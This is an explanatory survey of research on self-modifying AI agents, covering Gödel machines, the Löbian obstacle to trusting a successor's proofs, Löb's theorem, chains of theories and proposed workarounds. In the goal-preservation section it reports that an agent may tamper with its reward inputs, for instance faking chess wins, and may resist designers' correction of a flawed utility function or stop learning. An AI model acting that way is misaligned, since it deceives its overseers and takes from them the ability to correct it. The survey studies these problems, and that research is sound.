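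Steunebrink had built Sleight, a system in which running programs can read and change their own code, variables and records of unfinished function calls. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to interrupt and inspect a process. By default, Sleight pauses the process during inspection. The pause matters because automated reasoning usually assumes that its data stay the same during the reasoning, and a Gödel machine's data include the changing state of the reasoner.

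The proofs were still missing. Steunebrink was encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs, so that a program running on Sleight could reason about them. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He was not too optimistic that one could start such a machine and wait for it to improve, and thought that developers might have to spend a lot of time interacting with their systems, testing and correcting them. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites itself, but uses tests instead of proofs.

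### Whether the goal survives

A Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but Schmidhuber argues that it could not simply choose a trivially easy goal, because it would first have to prove the rewrite useful according to its present utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches the same conclusion about an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

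In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any such change at any time. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. They measure the agent's performance by its original utility function, even if it later adopts another.

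Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 in all circumstances. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even after a modification.
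- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts how its modified self will act.

For example, let γ be 0.9, so the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. Suppose normal play earns an average reward of 0.5 per move. After the change, every move looks equally good to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per move.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of setting utility to 1 | Choice |
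|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, which gives the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before, so it is indifferent to the change and could ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent counts a utility of 0.5 for the current move and then the poor results of its careless successor.

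Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Suppose the agent adopted a successor that would act worse after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the successor would have a lower expected value than the old policy, and an optimal agent would not have chosen it. The same argument applies to each later choice of successor. The theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties between equally good options arbitrarily, whereas the 2011 result relied on requiring a strict gain.

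The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor may be badly prepared for others. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it. The guarantee protects the utility function but not its inputs, so the realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. A Gödel machine whose utility is a sum of reward inputs has the same weakness, because it could validly prove that tampering with those inputs would raise the sum.

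An agent may also preserve the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring its environment, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

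### Trust in later proofs

The realistic agent can evaluate any successor exactly, but a Gödel machine has to prove what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the machine often cannot prove this, even when the rewrite is plainly safe.

The rewrite that installs the faster sorting routine keeps the searcher, so the new machine will make further rewrites whenever it finds proofs for them. To prove that the rewrite is an improvement, the old machine must show that the new machine's proofs are reliable. If both use the same axioms, the old machine would at least have to prove those axioms consistent, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

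Fallenstein and Soares find a related difficulty with the other side of the target theorem, the value of carrying on unchanged. If the axioms were inconsistent, the unmodified machine could prove anything, and by luck it might soon accept the best possible rewrite. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any proposed rewrite is strictly better than waiting. The relaxed theorem with ≥ does not help, because the lucky rewrite might still beat the proposed one. The first version of the sorting example avoids this difficulty only because its limit of 7 steps per task caps what waiting could earn, whatever the searcher accepts, and few real tasks have such a limit.

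The objection does not refute the optimality theorem, since a rewrite proved useful from true axioms is useful. But it means the machine may never find proofs for the rewrites that matter most to a self-improving agent, which are those that let it keep improving. Fallenstein and Soares mention that a Gödel machine could restrict itself to successors that use weaker theories than its own, but they consider this undesirable.

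## Why can an agent not prove that its successor's reasoning is sound?

The problem that Fallenstein and Soares found in the Gödel machine affects any agent that acts only on proofs and wants a successor that does the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the general argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). In their model, each agent approves a successor much like itself, with the same goal, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They named the problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

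### From "proved" to "true"

Suppose the parent in the register task works by proof instead of calculation, writing a pair of numbers only after it has proved from its axioms that they sum to 8 and multiply to 12. It could also build a child that follows the same rule with the same axioms but searches for proofs much faster, with no limit on their length. Building the child is also an action, so the parent must first prove that doing so serves the goal.

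The formula □P means "there is a proof of P from the axioms". One can encode proofs as numbers and check them by calculation, so □P is itself a statement of arithmetic, and the parent can reason about what its child might prove. D(b) means "the child takes action b", and G(b) means "action b serves the goal". An arrow means "if … then", and ∀b means "for every action b".

| Step | In words | In symbols | Can the parent prove it? |
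|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The child takes an action only if there is a proof that the action serves the goal. | ∀b: D(b) → □G(b) | Yes, by reading the child's code |
| 2 | If there is a proof that an action serves the goal, the action does serve it. | ∀b: □G(b) → G(b) | **No. The argument fails here.** |
| 3 | Every action the child takes serves the goal. | ∀b: D(b) → G(b) | Only with step 2 |
| 4 | Building the child, c, serves the goal. | G(c) | Only with step 3 |

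Step 4 assumes that a child that does nothing is acceptable, as it was for the guarded child.

The parent does not need step 2 when it acts on a proof of its own, although it may seem to, which can make step 2 look like the safest line in the table. Once the parent has proved G(b), G(b) is one of its theorems, and it needs no general principle about proofs. It has not seen the child's future proofs, so it can rely on them only if it knows that any proof from these axioms, whoever finds it, has a true conclusion.

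The pair 4 and 4 shows why this is hard. The parent can calculate that the product is 16, so it knows that G(b) is false for this pair. Step 2 then means that nobody will ever find a proof that 4 × 4 = 12. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. If they contain a contradiction, every statement follows from it, and the child might find such a proof and write 4 and 4. The parent therefore has to prove that the child's theory is consistent, as Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

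The guarded child adds and multiplies each pair before writing it, so it never writes a wrong one. The proof-searching child never does either, if the axioms are consistent. The parent can approve only the guarded child because it can follow that child's calculation through the code, whereas the safety of the proof search depends on the axioms being consistent.

### Löb's theorem

Löb showed in 1955 that the trouble extends to every statement, including those the parent cannot settle by calculation. His theorem reads:

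if a theory proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. This is so even though every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true of the whole numbers. The same limit applies to stronger theories of the usual kind.

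The parent can therefore establish step 2 for an action only if it could already prove that the action serves the goal, in which case it doesn't need the child's proof. A parent that could prove step 2 for every pair of numbers could also prove that 4 × 4 = 12.

The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability, which Löb formulated to replace a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939:

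- If the theory proves A, it also proves □A. Checking a proof is a calculation, and the theory can reproduce any finite calculation.
- The theory proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- The theory proves □A → □□A. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem of the theory itself.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then P." One can construct L in arithmetic by much the same technique that lets a program use its own code. The theory proves each line below.

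| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 1 has a proof |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Combining proofs, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Combining proofs again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | The third fact |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | **The assumption of the theorem** |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is what L states, by line 1 |
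| 10 | □L | Line 9 has a proof |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any P and show that if L is provable, then P is provable. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P. Together these give "if L is provable, then P", which is the sentence L itself, so the theory proves L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. The equivalence includes □H → H, so H is provable by Löb's theorem, even though nothing obvious makes H true or false. The theorem is an obstacle to verifying a successor, but programs that read each other's code can also use it to cooperate.

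### Consistency and soundness

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which stopped the Gödel machine from proving its own axioms consistent, is a special case. Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, derives it by letting P be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The assumption of Löb's theorem becomes

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

The theory can disprove 0 = 1, so within the theory □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), or "there is no proof of 0 = 1". This means that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 also proves 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

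In the register task, a proof of consistency would be enough. Any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove the right answer to a finite calculation, so it could prove a wrong one only by contradicting itself. Other goals require more. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a consistent theory, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic of its own consistency. But the new theory includes the false theorem that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually stop. A child with this theory could wait forever for that program to finish. The parent therefore needs to know that the child's theory is sound, meaning that what it proves is true, at least for the kinds of statement the child will act on.

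The problem arises even if the successor is no cleverer than the agent, or is identical to it. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent considering a change to its source code cannot affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. An agent that changes nothing faces the same difficulty. In an example from Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, a chess player decides whether to think for another minute, which is sensible only if the further thinking will aim at winning. If the player acts only on proofs, it has to establish in advance that whatever it proves during that minute will be true.

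### A chain that runs down

Löb's theorem leaves the parent free to approve a child whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Form T₁ by adding a statement of trust in T₀, which says, for every property P that arithmetic can express:

∀x: if T₀ proves P(x), then P(x).

Adding the same statement about T₁ to T₁ gives T₂, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can complete step 2 for a child that reasons in T₂, because the missing principle is one of its axioms. That child can approve a successor with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. The agent with T₀ cannot approve another with T₀, and any further successor would need a theory weaker than ordinary arithmetic. Starting from T₃ therefore allows three handovers, and starting from T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand.

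An agent that starts with all the trust statements at once can still make only finitely many handovers. Let T_ω be the theory that contains every axiom of T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest. An agent with T_ω can approve a child with any theory in the series, but not a child with T_ω itself. It has to pick a theory for the child, say T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and that choice fixes the number of handovers from then on. Logicians can extend the series by numbering the theories with ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. This doesn't help either, because each handover moves to a smaller ordinal, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

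A chain built in some other way might go on forever, depending on how much each agent needs to trust the next. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) describes an endless computable sequence of theories, each of which proves that its successor is Σ₁-sound. A Σ₁-sound theory proves no false statement of the form "some number has this checkable property". Any statement that a given program stops can be put in this form. A parent that needs to trust its child only about such statements can therefore, in principle, avoid the descent.

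This is impossible if each agent also trusts its successor on slightly more complex statements. A theory is Σ₂-sound if every statement it proves of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …" is true. An example of such a statement is "there is a program that never writes a wrong pair on any input". No program can list an endless sequence of Σ₂-sound theories in which each proves the Σ₂-soundness of the next. An endless line of agents that compute their successors from their own code, without outside input, would produce such a list. The result applies to T₁, T₂ and the others because their trust statements cover Σ₂ statements and far more.

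Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, rule out all endless chains, computable or not, for a stronger kind of soundness that also covers statements about all sets of numbers. This lets them give each theory a rank, an ordinal that drops at every step down a chain. For a large class of theories, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, logicians' usual measure of a theory's strength. *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) repeats a short proof that no endless chain exists. The proof adds to a basic theory the assumption that such a chain exists, and shows that the combined theory would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the combined theory is inconsistent, so the assumption is false. The theorem that prevents an agent from approving an equal therefore also rules out an endless line of agents in which each approves the next.

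These results apply to theories that are sound in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless chains whose theories never fall below a chosen strength, but these chains have other peculiarities.

### What a weaker theory can no longer prove

Each step down the series costs the agent real mathematics. The best-known example is a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the numbers grow:

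| Base | Number written in that base | Value | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2² | 4 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | 26 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | 41 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 2·5² + 2·5 | 60 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | 83 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that the same happens for every starting number. The last column of the table shows why. Replacing the base with ω turns each number into an ordinal. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals fall at every step even when the values rise. Ordinals cannot fall forever, so the sequence must end.

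Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, since in principle one can write out the whole calculation, but it cannot prove this for all starting numbers at once, as *Ackermann and Goodstein go functorial* (2020) recounts. The general proof requires that there be no endless descent among the ordinals below ε₀ (the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on), and Gerhard Gentzen had already shown that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the corresponding induction principle.

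*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states exactly how much trust is missing. It considers all Goodstein sequences whose bases can be computed by programs that use only loops with a length fixed in advance. Given the axioms of Peano arithmetic, all these sequences end if and only if every program that Peano arithmetic proves will stop does stop. T₁'s trust in T₀ includes the claim about programs, so T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem, which T₀ does not prove.

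*Goodstein revisited* (2014) explains how Gentzen's work links a fact about sequences of numbers to an equivalent fact about proofs. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic, and gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If a contradiction existed, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals. Anyone who can rule out such sequences can therefore rule out contradictions in Peano arithmetic.

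This loss would force an agent to reject some correct programs. Suppose an agent requires proof that every tool eventually finishes, and someone proposes a tool that runs the Goodstein sequence from any number the user enters and reports when it reaches 0. An agent with T₁ can accept the tool, but its child with T₀ has to refuse it, although the code is correct. Few practical programs depend on Goodstein's theorem, so an agent might never notice this particular loss. But agents are usually built to be more able than their predecessors, and here every generation can prove less than the one before.

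### Approving actions one at a time

The obstacle arises when the parent tries to approve all of the child's actions at once. Suppose the child instead submits each action to the parent, together with a proof that the action serves the goal. The parent checks the proof line by line, and since both use the same axioms, the conclusion is a theorem for the parent too. The parent never has to prove that the child's proofs are sound in general.

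Yudkowsky and Herreshoff exclude this arrangement with the Vingean principle, which makes Vingean reflection (trust without exact prediction) a formal rule. The successor's actions may appear only in general statements such as "for every action b". The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him on the trouble writers have with intelligences greater than our own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well by making them. Its programmers could not do this, and if they had insisted on approving each move by their own judgement, Deep Blue would have played no better than they did. Their confidence came from knowing how the program searched for good moves.

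Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so a parent that checks its child's proofs is better off than a programmer who second-guesses a chess program's moves. The parent could benefit from proofs it would never have found alone. But because the child must wait for the parent to check each proof, it can act only as fast as the parent can check, and it cannot act where the parent is absent. This is a serious limitation if the parent built the child to delegate work.

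The arrangement fails completely for self-modification, because the child replaces the parent and nobody is left to check its proofs. The parent could leave its proof checker behind, with sole control over the registers. But a proof checker that carries out any action with a valid proof is itself a child that acts only on proofs. Before handing over to it, the parent would have to prove that whatever the checker accepts is true, which is step 2 again.

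### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed about real AI

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not present their agents as a design for AI. In the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He conceded that first-order logic, the paper's formal language, is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip.

He studies proofs because small risks add up over many changes, which is also the reason for Scrivens's risk budgets. He argues that when a change is to code that affects how the agent represents its goals, average performance on a set of test problems cannot make the risk of each change small enough. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true. He expects the early stages of self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, whose behaviour is predictable enough for something like proof to apply.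 He suggests this approach only for certain kinds of change at some stages of development, and says the aim is not absolute safety.

Yudkowsky compares the paper to a description of a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from building Deep Blue, but someone who could not give it would be confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program has to compute, and would have little hope of building a practical one. He thinks the same may be true of stable self-modification, though he is not certain the comparison holds. In MIRI's 2015 report on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

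The post also lists problems that the paper leaves unsolved. One is how to handle agents that reason with probabilities. A valid proof stays valid whatever the child learns later, so a parent that trusts the child's axioms can accept the conclusion without knowing what else the child knows. Probabilistic conclusions lack this property, because an action that looks good on some of the evidence may look bad on all of it, and the paper offers only a very crude extension to such cases. Another problem is how agents with limited computing power should decide whether to modify themselves. They cannot find the best possible action, and a rule that accepts any action that is good enough would also allow needlessly poor successors. Yudkowsky considered Schmidhuber's criterion for switching to new code underspecified, so he had no satisfactory rule for such agents.

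## What ways round this limit have been found, and what do they cost?

Researchers have found several methods that let an agent approve successors like itself despite Löb's theorem, but each has a drawback. Most of the logical methods restrict the goals an agent can pass on or weaken what its approval guarantees. Methods that replace proofs with probabilities require the agent to judge how well its own later calculations will turn out.

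### A default for when no proof turns up

Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a default plan, which can be as simple as doing nothing, and a program called the suggester that tries to improve on it. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the default, so nobody has to trust the suggester.

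The design resembles a Gödel machine, except that it compares each action with a plan that doesn't have to involve proof search, rather than with continuing unchanged.

Suppose the suggester proposes to install a successor of the same design. The parent can show that this is at least as good as its own default if it can prove that

- the action really installs the successor;
- the successor's default, followed on its own, would do at least as well as the parent's default;
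- whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.

The successor will either follow its default or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. If what it proves is true, it does at least as well as its default in both cases, and therefore at least as well as the parent's default.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) allows for installations that fail. The parent then has to prove that the attempt is worthwhile even if a successful installation earns only what the child's default would earn. In the register task, suppose the parent's default is to leave the registers alone and a failed installation costs 1,000 dollars. If the child's default is to try pairs until it finds 2 and 6, which earns 20 dollars, the parent can accept a failure risk of up to about 2%. If the child's default is also to do nothing, the parent can't accept any risk.

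The parent still has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, so the design alone does not remove the need for weaker and weaker theories.

### The task that is always left for later

A theory that includes an axiom saying its own theorems are true is inconsistent, so the missing trust can't be added this way. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that depends very little on the details of formal proof.

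In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants a certain button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it does not press it now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

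For the suggester, pressing the button is the default action. Doing nothing amounts to installing an identical successor with the same default, and because delay carries no penalty, the successor's default is as good as the agent's own. Once the agent trusts its own theory, it can prove that doing nothing is as good as pressing the button.

An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove this, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox. They add that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same paradox.

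### Endless chains of theories

Trust in a successor can go on forever if it covers only some kinds of statement. Fallenstein and Soares draw on a 2013 report by Fallenstein, which describes an endless series of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. One can build such a series as follows. Number all the possible proofs in ZFC, and let the theory Wₙ consist of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom:

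if none of the first n proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction, then Wₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can check the first n proofs by calculation. If ZFC is consistent, the check finds no contradiction, so Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then every Wₙ is consistent too, and all the extra axioms are true. To prove this, first suppose that ZFC had a contradiction at proof number k. From Wₖ onwards the extra axiom would then require nothing, so those theories would be consistent if Peano arithmetic is. This would make the axiom of Wₖ₋₁ true, so Wₖ₋₁ would also be consistent, and so on back to W₀. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, every Wₙ is consistent. Now suppose that some Wₙ were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by calculation, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness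 theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that it is consistent.

For goals whose failure would show up after a finite time, such as "the successor never writes a wrong pair", the agent only needs to know that the successor's theory is consistent. If the successor did write a wrong pair, the theory could prove this by calculation. If the theory had also proved that the successor never writes one, it would be inconsistent.

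The button goal is different because no finite wait can show that nobody will ever press the button. So an agent with Wₙ cannot rely on its successor's proof that the button will get pressed and has to press it itself.

An earlier version of the chain, in which each theory trusts the next on every statement, does lead to endless delay, according to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop. Building that version in the way just described gives theories that are consistent but that each prove ZFC contains a contradiction. The agent leaves the button to its successor because its theory wrongly implies that the trust will run out in some later generation and that the agent of that generation will press the button.

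Fallenstein and Soares also fit ordinary rewards into this scheme by discounting later ones. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step from the moment it presses the button, with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The claim that never pressing is as good as pressing now fails within seven steps, because by then an agent that pressed at the start has earned about 5.2, and one that never presses can earn at most 4.8 from all the remaining steps. Discounting also discourages waiting, since a successor that presses one step later earns only 9.

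The chain of theories never ends, but each successor uses a different theory from its predecessor, so an agent can approve a slightly altered version of itself but not an exact copy. According to the workshop summary, such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

### One theory for every generation

Parametric polymorphism, which Fallenstein devised and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their 2013 paper, lets every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where one polymorphic procedure works for many kinds of data. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number, no axiom fixes its value, and the trust axiom loses 1 each time the agent uses it:

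if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Every theorem of this theory is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust axiom requires nothing. If the theorems are true when κ is n, the trust axiom is true when κ is n + 1, so the theorems are also true when κ is n + 1.

Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to no wrong pair in the next κ steps. After one step, it will hand over to an exact copy, which will act only if it can prove that the κ steps after the handover are free of wrong pairs. By the trust axiom, the parent can rely on κ − 1 of those steps being free of wrong pairs. Adding its own step gives the κ steps its rule requires. Since the theorems are true for every κ, no generation ever writes a wrong pair.

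The workshop summary finds that a later form of the method, which it calls "model polymorphism", avoids the procrastination paradox and allows an agent to leave its code unchanged. But the agent trusts only a copy's later decisions. If it sees that a copy has already worked through the same decision and chosen an action, it still has to work through the decision itself. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent trusts its future self only because that self is in the future.

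In a 2015 paper, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of self-trust in HOL4, a program that helps people construct and check formal proofs. They assume that a certain very large infinite set exists, which the prover's own logic (HOL) cannot prove, and use it to build a model of the logic inside the logic. Anything the logic proves is true in the model, and they show how to ensure that a statement means the same inside the model as outside it. Someone who proves that a statement is provable can therefore conclude the statement itself. With an endless hierarchy of such sets, they also implement model polymorphism. Their work shows that the method can run on a real prover, but its users have to accept axioms stronger than the prover's own.

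### Acting on the knowledge that a proof exists

An agent could also change what it requires before it acts. Suppose a parent uses an assistant that searches for proofs using the parent's own axioms. If the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the parent knows only that the statement is provable and must still check the proof line by line. The same is true if the parent finds its own earlier result in a notebook.

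Weaver adds a predicate "assertible" to the theory, meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. The axioms allow "A is assertible" to be inferred from a sentence A, but not the reverse, which would make a version of the liar paradox derivable. For the same reason, the logic does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule outside the logic that "A is assertible" permits any action A would permit. The parent can then act on the assistant's report without inferring that A is true.

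Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, no false statement of arithmetic becomes assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is a consistent but false theory. With it, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, which could permit disastrous actions.

The method lets an agent use particular results, but a parent that builds an independent child has to approve all of the child's future judgements at once. Weaver suggests avoiding this by allowing the child only to think, or by limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. He also describes an endless line of agents, each of which may act once it can show that its goal is "assertibly assertible …" to a certain depth. Each agent's depth is one more than its successor's. Whole numbers cannot decrease forever, so the depths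 have to remain symbols without definite values. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and thinks it unlikely that a standard one exists for the problem as posed.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes the definition of a good successor instead. In its example, a program must decide whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. It and every later program should take the chocolate. One could define a program as good if every program in every finite chain of successors starting from it takes the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, a program that accepts only successors it can prove good in this sense cannot accept itself.

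Under the post's new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that can be proved good in this same sense. A program written to do both meets the definition. It can verify this from its own code, so it accepts itself.

The program proves only that each successor will come with a proof. To conclude that every successor takes the chocolate, the designers must assume that the proofs are true, but they have to trust the axioms anyway. This limitation matters little if they only want the chain to be safe. It matters more if the agent has to plan ahead, because the agent still cannot conclude that its successors will take the chocolate. The program also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts a proof that a proof exists. The post calls the solution brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

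### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Löb's argument applies to knowledge and belief as well as to proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) turns the three facts about provability that Löb's proof uses into conditions on an agent: it knows every theorem of its logic, it knows what follows from what it knows, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The most common logics of knowledge satisfy all three and also include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows every sentence, including false ones. The usual logic of belief fails in a similar way because it includes the axiom that beliefs do not contradict each other.

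Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle. He argues that human-like agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and that all standard logics of this kind include the first two conditions, so the last is the natural one to give up. An agent would then sometimes know things without knowing that it knows them, which seems acceptable for people. Giving up that condition does not help the parent in the register task, because the parent's "knowledge" consists of proofs, and any theory with ordinary arithmetic satisfies the condition automatically.

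### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's proof combines a proof of "if A, then B" with a proof of A to get a proof of B. If an agent instead gives "if A, then B" and A a probability of 0.9 each, B may have a probability of only 0.8. An agent that reasons with probabilities might therefore trust itself to a degree that a proof-based agent cannot.

The best-developed example is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as a price, and sets prices so that no trading strategy with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If today's price were regularly below the price expected next year, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. In the long run, a logical inductor's current probabilities therefore agree with the ones it expects to assign later. Given that it will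 later assign a statement a probability of 0.8, it assigns about 0.8 now.

The method's guarantees hold only in the long run. It is computable but far too slow for practical use, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. In a comment under the 2025 post, its author adds that a logical inductor limits distortions of its beliefs only in the sense that they must be finite over unlimited time. This does not rule out a serious distortion when an agent is about to make an irreversible change.

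### Choosing a whole policy at once

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. An agent's design tiles if the agent trusts its later self in this sense.

Many ordinary agents would want to rewrite themselves in some situations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 45 dollars on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent money, so an agent that maximises its expected winnings will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory,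 which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays without any rewrite.

Demski and colleagues prove their results for agents of this kind. A policy π assigns an action to every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the policy to give particular responses to other observations. To get the effective policy, eff(π), one replaces each self-modification with a harmless action that looks the same from outside, and writes the forced responses directly into the policy. One repeats this until no self-modifications are left. For example:

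| Observation | Policy π | Effective policy eff(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rewire itself to write 2 and 6 on Tuesday | Pretend to rewire itself |
| Tuesday | Leave the registers alone | Write 2 and 6 |

Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses the best whole policy never strictly prefers one that modifies itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy, which is the outward behaviour it produces. A self-modifying policy is then worth no more than one that behaves the same way without self-modification. The assumption would fail in a world that rewarded agents for modifying themselves, regardless of how they behaved.

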